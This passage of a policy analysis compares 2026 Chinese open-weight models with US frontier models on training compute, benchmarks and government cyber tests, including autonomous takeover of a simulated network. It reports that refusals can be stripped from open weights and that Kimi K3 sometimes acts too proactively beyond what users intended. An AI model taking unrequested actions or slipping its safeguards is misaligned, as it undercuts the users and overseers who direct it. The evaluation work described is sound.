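| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below both | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 4.6 × 10^24 | Very probably below both | *K2-Horizon* for parameters |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 billion (guess) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 8 × 10^24 | Probably below both | The Decoder for the size of GLM-5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | At the European threshold | *DeepSeek-V4* |
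| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | Probably between the thresholds | Moonshot AI for parameters |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Unknown, of 2.4 trillion in total | Unknown | No estimate | Unknown | 华尔街见闻 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Unknown | Unknown | No estimate | Possibly below both | None |

Only two of the seven rows are based on complete figures from the developer, which is DeepSeek in both cases. In 2025, outsiders could calculate the training compute of V3, R1 and Kimi K2 within a reasonable margin, but they can't do this for the strongest open-weight model of July 2026.

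Chinese developers are also improving their models in different ways. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅, describes K3 as Moonshot's bet on larger pre-training after relying more on distillation and reinforcement learning. Z.ai instead put more compute into post-training on the same base model. Both approaches raise total training compute, but post-training has so far added far less for each gain in ability.

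### Expert science and software

V4-Flash took only about an eighth as much compute to train as GPT-4, and it scores only slightly higher on older tests. Its base model gets 88.7 per cent on MMLU and 69.5 on HumanEval, against 86.4 and 67.0 for GPT-4's base model. The differences are larger after post-training, on harder questions. The original GPT-4 got 35.7 per cent on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while V4-Pro, trained with less than half of GPT-4's compute, gets 90 per cent on the test's hardest subset.

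That last figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on its own servers at the highest reasoning setting, on nine tests in five fields. To combine the results it borrowed a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

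CAISI gives every model a capability score and every task a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit the observed results. It weights the five fields equally and scales the scores so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro makes its odds about 12 times as high, so it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

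CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. GPT-5.4 mini, at 749 points, was roughly its equal. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 used most of the same tests, so the models can stand side by side:

| Test (%) | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 87 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
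| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 73 | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41 | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | – | 46 | – | 63 | 79 | – |

The models are close together on GPQA and far apart on PortBench. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers can't train on its tasks, even by accident. In contrast, V4-Pro comes within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, where scores are already close to the maximum.

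The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about how far behind V4-Pro is. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model is about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, and *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results. That estimate is still an average, and V4-Pro was far behind at hacking and on PortBench but hardly behind in mathematics.

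Moonshot's figures for K3 need the same caution, but the company compared K3 with stronger rivals, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were the leading public models in July.

| Test | Content | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Fixing problems in large code bases | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE | Very hard software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
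| SWE-Marathon | Very long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |

All the models ran at maximum reasoning effort, but with different software around them. K3 mostly used Moonshot's own coding tool. Its lead on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Moonshot had adjusted that test to run on a slower chip, and because Fable 5's safeguards interrupted it on 35 per cent of the tasks and passed requests to a weaker model. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 behind both rivals overall. The independent tester Artificial Analysis agrees but found the gap small. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the tester's combined index, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for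 GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, the next open-weight model, scored 51.1.

CritPt is probably the most useful of these tests for telling models apart. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, scores 87 per cent on GPQA, not far below K3's 93.5. On CritPt it scores 3.1 per cent, according to a comparison of the developers' own figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

K2-Horizon shows a similar pattern on a much smaller compute budget. Its developers rank it first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It beat one version of GPT-5.6 at using software tools and two versions in a simulated bank, but fell well short on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam. The ranking probably leaves out K3, since *K2-Horizon* describes GLM-5.2 as far ahead of every other open-weight model on CritPt, and K3 had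 already scored higher than GLM-5.2 in July.

Moonshot also published examples of long tasks. K3 reproduced a set of known relations in the physics of neutron stars in about two hours, which Moonshot thinks would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. In a single 48-hour run, it designed a small chip and checked the design in simulation. Companies naturally publish their best cases, so the examples are weak evidence of how often K3 fails. But the chip run shows that a model with perhaps the same training compute as GPT-4 could work for two days without help, which was far beyond GPT-4.

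### Attacks on software and networks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together, and they published the results a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker has to take it over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

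| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview, in CAISI's earlier report) |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run any code the attacker wants | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | – | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

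OpenAI's tests in mid-2025 had used different simulated networks, and neither gpt-oss-120b nor the larger o3 completed any of them. A year later K3, an open-weight model, took over a simulated network from start to finish. K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent, and the average step it reached is a better measure of the gap to the American models. The simulation was also easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that a route through it existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access and told it to.

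K3's limits were clearer in the exploit results. It made progress on many of the vulnerabilities but never reached the most serious outcome, which the best American models reached about half the time. K3 came much closer than any open-weight model of 2025 to being able to carry out the automated attacks that Biden's executive order had listed as a hazard, but it was still some way off.

The security company Irregular tested K3 on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 performed strongly on bounded technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

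GLM-5.2 ranks below K3, but it is closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

American developers had by then added safeguards against this kind of use. Moonshot noted that on its internal coding test of 80 tasks, some of them security tasks, Fable 5's safeguards diverted 13 tasks to a weaker model, Fable 5 refused one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's security filter stopped ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

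Because of these safeguards, the scores alone don't show which model would help an attacker most. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, points out that the public can't use the models in that state. K3 without restrictions may be more useful to an actual attacker than a stronger model that refuses to help.

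### Biology and independent action

The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how willing GLM-5.2 is to help but not how useful its help would be.

V4-Pro's general ability is indirect evidence that it could be dangerous in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology as a precaution in August 2025, and by CAISI's measure V4-Pro reached GPT-5's overall level about eight months later. If that level justified extra safeguards for GPT-5, it is a good reason to test V4-Pro for the same danger, since its weights are public. It doesn't prove the danger, because CAISI's overall score includes no tests like the ones on laboratory procedures where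 models fell short of experts in 2025.

The third hazard in the executive order was the evasion of human control. The network test shows that K3 can act independently over many steps, but a person had told it to. Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive, making decisions its user did not expect when instructions are unclear or a small problem comes up, and advises users to set explicit limits. Such decisions show poor judgement about what the user wants rather than deception. The government assessments of V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 covered skills and safeguards, but did not test whether the models would deceive the people supervising them.

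Skill at AI research also matters, because a developer could use a model to build its successor. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, late in K3's development. On MLS-Bench-Lite, which gives models five hours to invent a better machine-learning method, K3 scored 48.3, against 49.9 for Fable 5 and 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was therefore about level with the best public models of its time in this field, though its training compute was just above the European threshold.

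### Whether a threshold still gives early warning

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all these results and still argue, with good reason, that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. With a threshold that covers those models, a government can see what is coming and prepare before smaller or open models catch up, even if it can't stop them.

The order of events in 2026 mostly fits this. Four closed models had taken over the simulated network before K3 did, and no open-weight model in these tests had matched the best American ones at writing exploits. Compute still makes a difference when methods stay the same. The same developer trained V4-Pro and V4-Flash with nearly the same data and recipe, but used almost four times as much compute for V4-Pro. V4-Pro's base model correctly answers 55 per cent of a set of short factual questions, compared with 30 per cent for V4-Flash's.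 The smaller model can make up the difference on reasoning tasks by thinking for longer, but it remains behind on the hardest agentic tasks.

If developers rely on distillation, the argument is stronger, because a distilled model can't come before the model it copies. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable model, though The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at exploits. This would make sense if the larger model refuses to write them, since there would be little to copy. But this is a conjecture, and hacking may simply be harder.

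The argument's weak point is its assumption that the most dangerous models of 2026 were also the largest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have the best results in CAISI's tables, but there is no public compute figure for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have quite possibly trained larger models since then without disclosing it, but if they haven't, the assumption is wrong.

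Training compute was also a poor predictor of capability among the open-weight models. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of CAISI's hacking puzzles and V4-Pro 32 per cent (an estimate from part of the test), although V4-Pro probably used more training compute. GLM-5.2 came out about two months later, and Z.ai had concentrated on post-training.

CAISI estimates that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to eight months behind the frontier, depending on the model and the skill, so a warning gives about that much time. Software companies can fix a lot of vulnerabilities in that time, and an AI developer can test its next model more carefully, but legislators can do very little. The European Commission, for example, had been considering a new value for its own threshold for more than a year without adopting one.

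The only warning about K3 came from tests that no American threshold had triggered. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published test results showing that the model could take over a small network. Moonshot released the weights four days later, on 27 July, as planned.

A compute threshold could give earlier notice of the next model. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot is planning a significantly larger Kimi K4, if it can get the chips. Training it would almost certainly take more than 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot intends to offer the model in the European Union, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training will cross the threshold, which could be months before anyone can download the weights. The American threshold would give no such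 notice unless K4 took at least five times the higher compute estimate for K3.
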